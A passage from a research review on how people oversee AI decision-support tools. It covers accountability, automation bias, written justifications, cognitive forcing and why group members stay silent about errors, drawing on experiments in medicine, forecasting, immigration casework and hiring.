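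Most written justifications in organisations probably don't meet these conditions well. A manager who approves a shortlist and then fills in a "reasons" box has already committed to the decision. If the reader is the head of personnel who bought the ranking tool, the manager also knows which answer will be welcome. A colleague from another department, who hasn't seen the scores and will ask how the manager checked them, would be a better audience.

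People at work also have more at stake than volunteers in a laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* tested the effect of accountability on staff from several advertising agencies, in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It found that accountability can lead managers to emphasise whatever is acceptable to the people they answer to, rather than the most accurate information.

Philip Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." A chapter on intelligence analysis from the National Academies calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends controlled field trials before agencies rely on it. Simply adding a box for reasons may therefore not improve human review, though a well-designed one might.

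### Accountability and automation bias

Some of the same researchers asked whether accountability makes people less likely to follow a machine's mistakes. Their earlier work shows how often people follow such mistakes without accountability. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right.

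The aid gave six instructions that contradicted the instruments. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They knew the aid made mistakes but often didn't check it against the instruments. They estimated that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. The aid still helped overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

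In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is the most direct evidence that expecting to justify one's decisions can reduce automation bias. But the task made checking unusually easy, because participants could glance at an instrument to see whether the aid was right. A hiring panel reviewing a "communication skills" score might feel just as accountable but not know what to check it against.

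The effect was harder to find among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline-type "glass-cockpit" pilots fly scenarios where they could make the same kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers had not assigned that feeling at random, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Perhaps pilots already feel answerable for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction adds little.

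*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more hopeful result from 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The result needs replication because each of the four groups had only about 13 students.

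Telling people that they are responsible seems to do less. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on an AI hiring aid in which reminding users that the final decision was theirs didn't help. That fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions fairly well, since a reminder doesn't give the user an audience or a reason to expect questions. Many organisations rely on such a reminder at the top of the screen.

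### Clinicians who had to justify antibiotics

Daniella Meeker and colleagues ran the best-known trial of compulsory written reasons, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2016. They wanted to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for illnesses that antibiotics do not help, such as influenza. The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The researchers randomly assigned practices to one or more of three interventions, or to none.

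Under "accountable justification", a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses was asked to type a reason, which appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the record showed "no justification given". Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to write anything. Another intervention suggested other treatments on the screen, and "peer comparison" emailed clinicians a comparison of their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

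Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits among clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions, and from 24.1% to 13.1% at practices with no intervention. The justification rule therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 18-point fall. A hospital without a comparison group could easily have attributed the whole fall to the rule.

The researchers then ended all the interventions and measured prescribing again a year later. The follow-up's estimates for the end of the trial differ slightly from those in the original paper.

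| Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the justification group and the group with no intervention shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6. CIDRAP reports that by then the justification group was no longer doing significantly better than the controls, while the peer comparison group still was. In Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers suggest that peer comparison made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image, whereas the justification rule depended on the prompt. If that is right, requiring reasons changes behaviour mainly while the requirement is in force, so an organisation has to keep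 it in place.

An earlier pilot found no benefit from requiring justification, but it was too small to detect an effect of the size that the main trial found. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, compared three clinicians who only had to justify prescriptions with four who had no intervention. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 8.0 points in the justification group and 8.6 points in the group with no intervention, with margins of error of roughly 10 points or more. A 2026 review of trials with children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, found that interventions with accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone. That supports the main trial, although the review doesn't separate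 the effect of written reasons from that of feedback.

The result applies only partly to AI recommendations. It shows that busy professionals change real decisions when they have to record a reason. But medical guidelines already said that antibiotics don't help with these illnesses, so the researchers could attach the prompt to a choice they knew was nearly always wrong. An organisation that reviews AI recommendations doesn't know in advance which ones are wrong.

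The trial also can't show whether clinicians thought harder. Some may have started to write a reason, realised they had none, and cancelled the order. Others may just have wanted to avoid typing. The difference hardly matters for antibiotics, since the decision is right either way, but it matters a great deal for AI recommendations, because a reviewer who avoids typing will take whichever option has no text box.

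### Forecasters who had to explain a change

Goodwin (2000) studied a task closer to AI review. Companies often use statistical software to forecast sales, and a person then adjusts the forecast for events the software doesn't account for, such as a promotion next month. People make unnecessary changes to reliable forecasts and ignore forecasts that would be a good starting point. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that people in four companies changed 75% of the statistical forecasts on average.

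Goodwin's experiment compared three remedies. The first kept the statistical forecast unless the forecaster explicitly asked to change it. The second required forecasters to record a reason for any change. The third had them enter the size of their adjustment, such as plus 50 units, instead of a whole new forecast. Requiring a request and requiring a reason both led people to make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy. Having them enter the adjustment was less successful.

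An explicit request worked even though it didn't require a reason, so part of the benefit of written reasons may come from making unnecessary changes slightly harder. If so, a confirmation button might give an organisation some of the same benefit with less effort, though without a record that anyone could audit.

Goodwin's result is good evidence about underreliance on AI recommendations. If reviewers often override a tool that is better than they are, asking them to explain each override should discourage the pointless ones. The result is much weaker evidence about overreliance, because forecasters who left a bad forecast alone did not have to give a reason. An organisation needs to know which of these problems it has before it copies the rule. Goodwin's forecasters also had a clear reason to intervene, since special events such as promotions disturbed otherwise regular patterns. Most panels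 would have weaker reasons for doubting a personality score.

### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

Reviewers usually write their reasons after seeing the recommendation. Cognitive forcing moves the effort earlier, before people can rely on the AI. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made the idea well known in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They compared three versions, in which people had to either decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to request it.

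In an experiment with 199 participants, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. An organisation that adopts cognitive forcing should therefore expect complaints, and may find that it helps less with reviewers who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the ones it is most concerned about.

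A more recent trial with doctors is less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues had 48 participants listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all of them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They told participants the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it got steadily worse during the trial. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

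Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave their own answer and their confidence in it, and then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

In the first block of ten recordings, participants got 81% right, less than the 90% they would have got by always following the AI. In the last block, the AI was wrong about every recording, so the 58% that participants got right were the ones where they overrode it.

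| Last ten recordings (AI always wrong) | AI's answer first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions (correct overrides) | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Wrong decisions (overreliance) | 35.4% | 47.9% |

The people who had recorded their own answer first did little better than a coin toss, but this doesn't quite show that cognitive forcing did harm. The two groups differed significantly in how their performance changed over the four blocks. However, a simple comparison of the last block alone, using the paper's averages and spreads, gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so chance could explain the 12.5-point gap. It is safer to conclude that recording an answer first gave no visible protection where it should have helped most. With 24 people in each group, the trial could still have missed a modest benefit.

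Doctors who had just written down the right answer may have abandoned it because they had lost confidence in their own judgement. The group that answered first stayed about equally accurate in its unassisted answers throughout, but became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happened because participants kept disagreeing with a tool that was supposedly 96% accurate, and many seem to have concluded that the errors were their own. After the experiment, 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

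Reviewers who answer independently can see when they disagree with the AI, but not who is right. Their disagreements might be more useful to someone who sees many cases. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time. If the AI is right about nine recordings in ten, their first answers will differ from its answers on about 30% of recordings. If it is wrong every time, they will differ on 75%. No single doctor could be sure what a run of disagreements meant, but a hospital that pooled the first answers of 24 doctors would almost certainly notice the change. Schlicker and colleagues make a related argument that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect such failures at scale.

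The trial's artificial conditions could have made errors either easier or harder to catch than they would be in a real hospital. The AI got worse very quickly and always in the same order, and no real hospital would keep a tool that was wrong ten times in a row. Tired colleagues, a queue of patients or months of good experience with the tool might have made participants less watchful, but the trial included none of these. Participants also lacked other information about the patient that could have exposed an error.

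Other evidence still favours having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect was particularly strong among physicians when a language model's explanation also came first. The heart-sound AI gave only a one-word classification, so doctors had no persuasive text to read before forming a view. Cognitive forcing may therefore be more useful with tools that write rationales, but the two experiments are too different for a comparison to show this.

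Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' version and the heart-sound version did not have to write reasons for their first answers. A doctor who had written "clear murmur between the beats" might have found it harder to switch to "normal" than one who had only clicked "abnormal". Tetlock and colleagues' work on bolstering suggests this, but it also implies that people who write reasons would defend wrong first answers more stubbornly.

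### Who has to explain

A rule requiring reasons also has to specify which decisions need them. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what officials should do next in immigration cases. The Home Office told the data protection regulator, the ICO, that the tool uses "business rules", which include or exclude certain conditions, to recommend the next action to consider. The aim is to save the time staff would otherwise spend searching for the next case.

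The campaign group Privacy International obtained manuals and training guides for the tool and attached them to its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), which it sent to the regulator. Under the procedure in the training material, officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Privacy International adds that officials have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. It asks what would stop officials with harsh targets and a backlog from approving recommendations without thinking, when that is so much less work.

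According to Eastern Eye (2024), the Home Office replied that the tool makes the work more efficient and that a human official reviews every recommendation. This doesn't really answer the objection, because an official can review every case and still accept too many recommendations if disagreeing takes ten minutes and agreeing takes one click. However, the manuals describe how the tool works, not how officials behave, so they don't establish that officials accept recommendations without scrutiny. Showing that would require acceptance rates and an independent judgment of which recommendations were wrong.

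Some arithmetic shows how strong the push could be. Suppose a reviewer has looked at a case and now has to choose. Getting it right is worth some number of minutes to the reviewer, who also wants to avoid writing. A reviewer who weighs these against each other will reject the recommendation only if

chance that it is wrong > 1/2 + (minutes to reject − minutes to accept) / (2 × value of being right)

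If a right decision is worth 20 minutes of a reviewer's time, and rejecting takes ten minutes of writing while accepting takes none, the threshold for rejecting is 1/2 + 10/40, or 75%. Reviewers who think a recommendation is 70% likely to be wrong will then accept it. If only acceptance needs a reason, the threshold falls to 25%, and reviewers will reject many recommendations that are probably right. If both need equally long reasons, the threshold returns to 50%. The distortion shrinks as reviewers care more about the outcome. If a right decision is worth 200 minutes, requiring reasons only for rejection raises the threshold to 52.5%.

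Reviewer A from the opening example overrode 85 of 1,000 recommendations, including 45 right ones, and accepted 60 wrong ones. If each written reason takes five minutes, and if A decides the same way under every rule, four possible rules compare as follows:

| Reasons required for | Notes to write | Time | Missed errors with a reason on record | Wrong overrides with a reason on record | Pushes A towards |
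|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections only | 85 | 7 hours | 0 of 60 | 45 of 45 | Accepting |
| Acceptances only | 915 | 76 hours | 60 of 60 | 0 of 45 | Rejecting |
| Every decision | 1,000 | 83 hours | 60 of 60 | 45 of 45 | Neither |
| A random tenth | 100 | 8 hours | About 6 of 60 | 4 or 5 of 45 | Neither |

Requiring reasons only for rejections is popular because it takes little time, and an organisation can learn from the reasons where its tool goes wrong. But it leaves no record of why someone accepted a bad recommendation, the error that most worries critics of human review. Requiring reasons for every decision removes the bias but takes about two working weeks, and people who have to write 1,000 notes will not write them well.

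Requiring reasons for a random sample of cases takes about as much work as requiring them only for rejections, and it doesn't favour accepting or rejecting the recommendation. It also comes closer to the conditions that make accountability useful, because reviewers know before they decide that someone may ask about any case. If reviewers learn which cases are in the sample only after deciding, they are likely to write a defence of the decision. If they learn on opening the file, they will give those cases careful attention but may not do the same for the other 90%. Drawing the sample after the decision seems better, provided that a colleague checks the file as well as the written reason. None of the experiments described above compared these four rules, so the case for sampling rests on this reasoning and on the broader accountability research.

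One-sided rules are sometimes right. Meeker and colleagues' antibiotic trial and Goodwin's experiment both used them successfully against choices that people were making too often. Asking for reasons only when reviewers reject a recommendation is sensible if they keep overriding a very accurate tool on a whim. The antibiotic trial also suggests a different approach, requiring a reason for the consequential action whatever the AI recommends. Officials would then have to justify enforcement against a migrant whether they or the tool proposed it, and would have nothing extra to write when they decided against it. This would push officials towards leniency, so adopting it means judging which mistakes are worse. The Home Office's rule also reflects such a judgement, since it favours whatever the tool proposes.

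### Reasons that become stock phrases

Even a well-aimed rule requiring reasons fails if people write nothing useful. Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs may interact and often asks for a reason if they prescribe both anyway. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Amy Grizzle and colleagues, 2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six medical centres for United States veterans. A reason was mandatory for the most serious class of alert, but 53% of those entries still amounted to "no reason provided". The researchers rated only 20% of the entries as useful to the pharmacist who had to check the prescription. Common reasons included "patient has been taking combination" and "patient being monitored".

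A pharmacist who reads a stock phrase can't tell whether the doctor considered the alert or clicked through without reading it. The phrase can still be true, as when a patient has taken two drugs together safely for years. A doctor who sees the same pointless alert every day has no reason to write a new sentence each time. The percentages also come from overrides of warnings, which may be more frequent and less accurate than the recommendations a hiring panel sees, so the figures don't apply directly to hiring.

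The antibiotic trial shows that a free-text box can still change behaviour, at least while it is there. One plausible difference from drug alerts is that other people could see the justification, which went into the patient's record under the clinician's name. If the clinician left the box blank, the record showed an embarrassing "no justification given". Clinicians could also easily choose not to prescribe. A doctor who overrides a drug alert usually has a patient who needs both drugs, so the text box only delays the prescription.

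Language models make weak reasons harder to spot. Anyone who read the file could see when a reviewer had typed "meets requirements" 50 times. Now a reviewer can have a chatbot write 50 different paragraphs without opening a single application, so the length and polish of a reason are almost no evidence that a person looked at the application.

An organisation could make justifications harder to fake by asking for a detail that a reviewer would find only by checking. A colleague can test "I listened to the answer at 4:10 and the transcript leaves out a sentence" by playing the recording, but has no way to test "The candidate's communication skills were carefully considered". Both take a few seconds to write. A reviewer could still invent a timestamp, but they would risk being caught if the organisation opened even a few of the files.

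## Studies of silence and challenge in groups

A panel member who plays an applicant's recording and notices a sentence missing from the transcript has a reason to distrust the score, but this changes the shortlist only if they tell the others. Researchers have studied for decades why people in this position often say nothing, but few of those studies involved an AI tool. The newer experiments on groups that work with AI are mostly small, and several measure how members felt but not whether they decided well.

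### Why someone with a doubt may say nothing

Suppose five people meet to approve the shortlist, and the most junior suspects that bad audio lowered some of the scores. She may keep quiet for fear of harming her standing. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). About 85% remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see them in a bad light, for example as a troublemaker. These are the memories of a small group, but interviews can uncover doubts that were never voiced and so don't appear in the minutes of meetings.

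People also follow unspoken rules about rank. James Detert and Amy Edmondson describe five in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). People assume that the boss is attached to the way things are done, that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head, that they shouldn't embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up damages careers. These beliefs helped predict silence even after the researchers accounted for other known influences. The junior panel member would break several of these rules by speaking, because she has a suspicion but no proof and the head of personnel who bought the tool is in the room. Her boss might welcome the objection, but people who never test such rules don't find out.

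Psychological safety, the shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake, helps explain why some teams speak up. Edmondson measured it in 51 teams at a manufacturing company for *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Teams with more of it asked for help and discussed errors more, and tended to perform better. The study was correlational, so success may also make a team feel safe. In an earlier study of hospital units, Edmondson had found that better-led teams reported more medication errors, probably because they were more willing to admit them. A lack of complaints about an AI tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool works well.

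The junior member may also look around the table, see four calm faces and conclude that she has misunderstood. Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s show how strong this pressure can be. Participants said which of three lines matched another in length after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors in about a third of these rounds, although people who answered alone made almost no mistakes. When one of the actors gave the right answer, conformity fell to roughly a quarter of its previous level. So one other person who voices a doubt might be enough to make her speak.

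Asch's actors stated their wrong answers aloud, but in many meetings people have to infer what the others think. James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors at 228 American companies for *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (2005). When a company was doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy, which made them less likely to raise those concerns. In the same way, a panel could unanimously approve a ranking that every member doubts.

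Another reason is that everyone can leave the job to someone else. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the fit ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The same effect could cancel out the benefit of a larger panel. If a lone reviewer would catch and report an error 60% of the time, but each of five reviewers would do so only 15% of the time, the chance that at least one of the five reports it is

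1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

which is slightly worse than having one reviewer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) returns to a warning from Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 called this spreading of responsibility the problem of "many hands". She also warned that people would use the computer as a scapegoat. Both problems can occur together when several public bodies rely on one document, as Birmingham's safety advisory group did with a police report that mentioned a football match an AI tool had invented.

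Groups can also miss an error when nobody is afraid and nobody shirks. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, no more than about a quarter did. Members mostly discussed what they all already knew. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies and found that groups with split information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all of it. The hiring panel's information is also split, since all five members have the score but only one has heard the recording.

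### What an AI recommendation might change

None of these classic studies involved an AI recommendation, so everything in this table is conjecture.

| Reason for silence | How an AI recommendation might strengthen it | How an AI recommendation might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear for standing or career | Members have to explain a departure from the tool, but not agreement with it | Criticising software need not offend a colleague |
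| Deference to rank | If the boss chose the tool, doubting its score may look like doubting the boss | A junior member can ask about the tool's error rate instead of attacking a senior colleague's opinion |
| Belief that the others agree | The recommendation works like an extra vote, cast before anyone speaks | A low confidence score gives everyone an excuse to voice doubts |
| Divided responsibility | Members assume that the vendor or the technical team has checked the tool | A log can name the person who approved each case |
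| Information that one member holds | The score gives the whole panel the same thing to talk about | A tool with access to every file could list facts that only one member has read |

The effect on information seems especially likely to do harm, because it can occur even when nobody fears the boss or trusts the machine. A score of 40 is short, known to everyone and first on the agenda, while the remark about the recording comes from one person and takes longer to explain. The effect on rank could be in either direction, depending on who bought the tool and how proud they are of it.

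### Whether managers punish overrides

People would have reason to fear overriding an AI if managers punished them for it. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam tested in a laboratory whether managers do. According to their press release on ResponseSource, decision-makers received an AI recommendation and either followed it or used their own judgment. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. The researchers varied how much of the AI's advice the managers could see.

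Managers paid lower bonuses to people who departed from the AI's advice, even when doing so led to a better decision and outcome. According to the press release, decision-makers then followed the AI too much for fear of losing money, and their decisions got worse. If this result holds, it is important because an organisation could train its reviewers to spot errors and then pay them to ignore those errors.

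It is hard to judge how much weight the result deserves, because the press release gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the penalty. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) repeats the claims without adding those figures. A 2% bonus cut would have very different implications from a 50% cut. The release also says that "many organisations" rely too much on AI, which a laboratory experiment can't establish.

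*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this. It models a person who treats an algorithm's recommendation as the default action. Departing from the default has a downside for that person, perhaps because an override could trigger an audit or because a doctor fears the consequences of leaving the recommended procedure. The person therefore responds too strongly to the recommendation, even without believing that the algorithm is right. If this is what keeps a panel quiet, better information about the tool's error rate will help less than a promise that nobody will suffer for a reasonable override.

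Other experiments found the opposite penalty, for relying on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when a personnel manager could see how much they used it. They expected the manager to mark them down, and when they evaluated other people's profiles, they did mark down those who relied more on AI. Having done the worker's job first did not make them more lenient. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found across 13 studies with 4,956 participants that people consistently gave lower pay to workers who used AI than to those who did not, including when they made real payments to gig workers.

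Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models why people might override an algorithm too often. Skilled workers sometimes know better than the algorithm, so overriding it looks like a sign of skill. Less skilled workers then override it too, to look skilled, although they would do better to follow it.

These findings can all be true, since the managers were judging different things. A manager who sees that someone leans heavily on AI may think the person is lazy or not very able. A manager who sees that an employee rejected the AI's recommendation in one case may think the employee took an unnecessary risk. An employee who worries about both judgements can avoid them by following the recommendation and presenting it as their own view. Whether employees do this is conjecture, but it would be about the worst result for human review, because the organisation would believe it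 had a second opinion when it had only the AI's.

Bonuses that depend on results might reduce both penalties. Holstein and colleagues suggest that they are most practical where organisations already log individual decisions and can follow the outcomes over time. But the managers in Kremer and colleagues' experiment reportedly penalised overrides that had turned out well. Showing managers the outcome may therefore not be enough, and an organisation might have to set the bonus formula in advance.

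### Surveys on reporting AI errors

WRITER (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses, surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees between December 2025 and January 2026. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of the employees had seen an AI tool at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally, because they feared retaliation. Among executives, 90% believed employees were comfortable raising concerns.

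The figures don't fully support the headline. Feeling unsafe is different from staying silent, and the published numbers don't show how many of the people who saw a harmful output kept it to themselves. About 336 employees had seen one and about 360 felt unsafe, but the two groups could overlap almost entirely or not at all.

The gap between executives and employees is also less stark than it looks. If 30% of employees feel unsafe, an executive could still honestly say that employees are comfortable on the whole. WRITER's account of its method doesn't mention matching executives with their own staff, so the survey can't show that particular leaders misjudge their employees.

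WRITER also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it advertises supervision and control as features of its product. Its press release calls its partner, Workplace Intelligence, an independent research firm, but Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* presents WRITER as a client with which it has run several campaigns. Every employee in the sample already used generative AI at work, so the survey leaves out people who avoid it, who may do so because they distrust it. Sources also disagree about which countries the survey covered. The press release names the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, the Benelux countries, France and Germany, while WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) includes Australia and omits Ireland and Benelux. HRreview describes the whole sample as British.

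Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne led a much larger survey with KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers about 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than half of the employees who used AI said they had hidden this or presented AI output as their own work, and about two thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating it. These questions concern hidden use rather than silence about errors, so they neither confirm nor contradict WRITER's figures. But hidden use also makes challenge harder, because a panel that thinks a colleague wrote a recommendation can't question it as AI output.

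### How groups use AI advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, compared groups and individuals who used an AI model to help predict whether defendants would reoffend. Groups followed the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation, and their accuracy varied less between different types of defendants. They also gave the AI more of the credit for right decisions.

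Some of the extra reliance could come from simple arithmetic. If each of three people would follow a recommendation 70% of the time and the majority decides, the group will follow it

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

of the time, without anyone feeling pressure to conform. A majority vote exaggerates whatever most members already tend to do. It would also exaggerate scepticism if most members doubted the recommendation, so a group should do better than an individual on errors that most people can see, and worse on errors that only a minority would notice. Chiang and colleagues' groups could discuss each case, so arithmetic may be only a small part of the explanation.

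The experiment compared groups using an AI with individuals using an AI, so it does not show whether talking to colleagues is better than asking a chatbot, a common choice at work. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders tested this in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025). More than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia one month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their final forecasts were worse than those of the people who talked to peers.

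This suggests that other people can restrain confidence in a way that a chatbot doesn't, since colleagues may visibly doubt a bold forecast. But a share price's movement over one month is largely luck, and a more optimistic group looks better whenever the price happens to jump. The executives were also asking for help with a forecast, not deciding whether to approve a recommendation that a tool had already made. Peers who had all read the same AI forecast might have reinforced it, as the groups in Chiang and colleagues' study did.

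A reviewer can also get a second opinion without holding a meeting. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments in which people saw a second opinion alongside the AI's recommendation. When it always appeared, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. The effect was the same whether the opinion came from a peer or another AI. When people could choose when to ask a peer, overreliance sometimes fell without this drawback. For a hiring panel, this favours letting members ask a colleague about files they find doubtful over attaching a second opinion to all 200.

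*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared people who saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Accuracy rose from about 70.6% with one adviser to 73.7% with three on a task about predicting income, and by a similar amount on a task about dating. Five advisers brought no further benefit, and the number of advisers made no significant difference on a task about reoffending. People with three advisers felt less free to decide for themselves. Everyone worked alone, so the experiment can't show how a panel would react if three AI tools agreed and one junior member disagreed with them.

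### Assigned and sincere dissent

If nobody objects voluntarily, a group can appoint someone to do it. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Members who faced sincere dissent came up with more solutions, and more original ones. Sincere dissent worked better than all three versions of the devil's advocate tested, including one in which the advocate was known to hold the assigned view. This implies that assigning the role weakens an objection even when the person believes it. Listeners may feel they don't have to answer an argument someone was told to make.

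A devil's advocate can still be better than no dissent. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that aimed for consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the result. An organisation that judges its meetings by participants' satisfaction could therefore drop a practice that improves its recommendations.

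Software can now act as devil's advocate, which spares a colleague the unpopularity. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues had a language model argue against either another AI's recommendation or the group's majority opinion. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately. People usually did not feel that the devil's advocate added much to their workload, and they gave higher ratings to the version that could reply to them. Chiang and colleagues wrote only of the "potential" for improvement, so this result needs replication before an organisation relies on it.

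If 90% of an AI tool's recommendations are right, a devil's advocate that objects to all of them will argue for the wrong side nine times out of ten, and group members will presumably learn to ignore it. It would make more sense to use one only where errors are likely or would do the most damage.

Later experiments tested whether AI can help the least powerful person in a group speak up. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee (2025) proposed a system in which a junior member privately sends a doubt to an AI tool. The tool rewords the doubt and presents it to the group as its own. Lee expected this to make junior members feel safer, because nobody else would know the doubt was theirs.

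*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI that produces its own counterarguments. The experiment had 48 participants in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. Every group made decisions both with and without the AI. Members, especially the juniors, were more satisfied with the discussion and the result when they had the AI, but they also reported a higher workload.

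The next experiment compared the simple version with Lee's idea. According to *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), 96 Korean participants formed 24 groups of the same kind and worked on two corporate decisions. Some groups chatted without AI, and others had an AI that occasionally posted counterarguments. In the rest, the AI also passed on the junior member's private messages anonymously, according to *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026).

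When the AI made its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied, and no less safe. They participated more when it passed on their messages, but their psychological safety and satisfaction fell, the opposite of what Lee had hoped for.

One likely explanation is that the messages weren't really anonymous. In a group where three people agree and one doesn't, everyone can guess who wrote the objection. The junior member also can't openly defend the point while the seniors discuss a reworded version of it. An AI that raises its own objections doesn't expose anyone, and a junior member who agrees with one of them has an ally, which made a large difference in Asch's experiments.

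The researchers mainly measured feelings and participation, so the results give little evidence about whether the groups made better decisions. If they divided the 24 groups evenly, only eight worked under each condition. The AI argued against the majority's view rather than another AI's recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show that a junior member would find it easier to question a score.

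### A meeting tool in the laboratory and in a firm

*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Emily, a chatbot built to help people exchange criticism about how they behave in meetings. People find this very hard to do in person. The paper cites a study in which only 2.6% of people told someone about a visible blemish. Emily worked with volunteers but later ran into trouble at a company.

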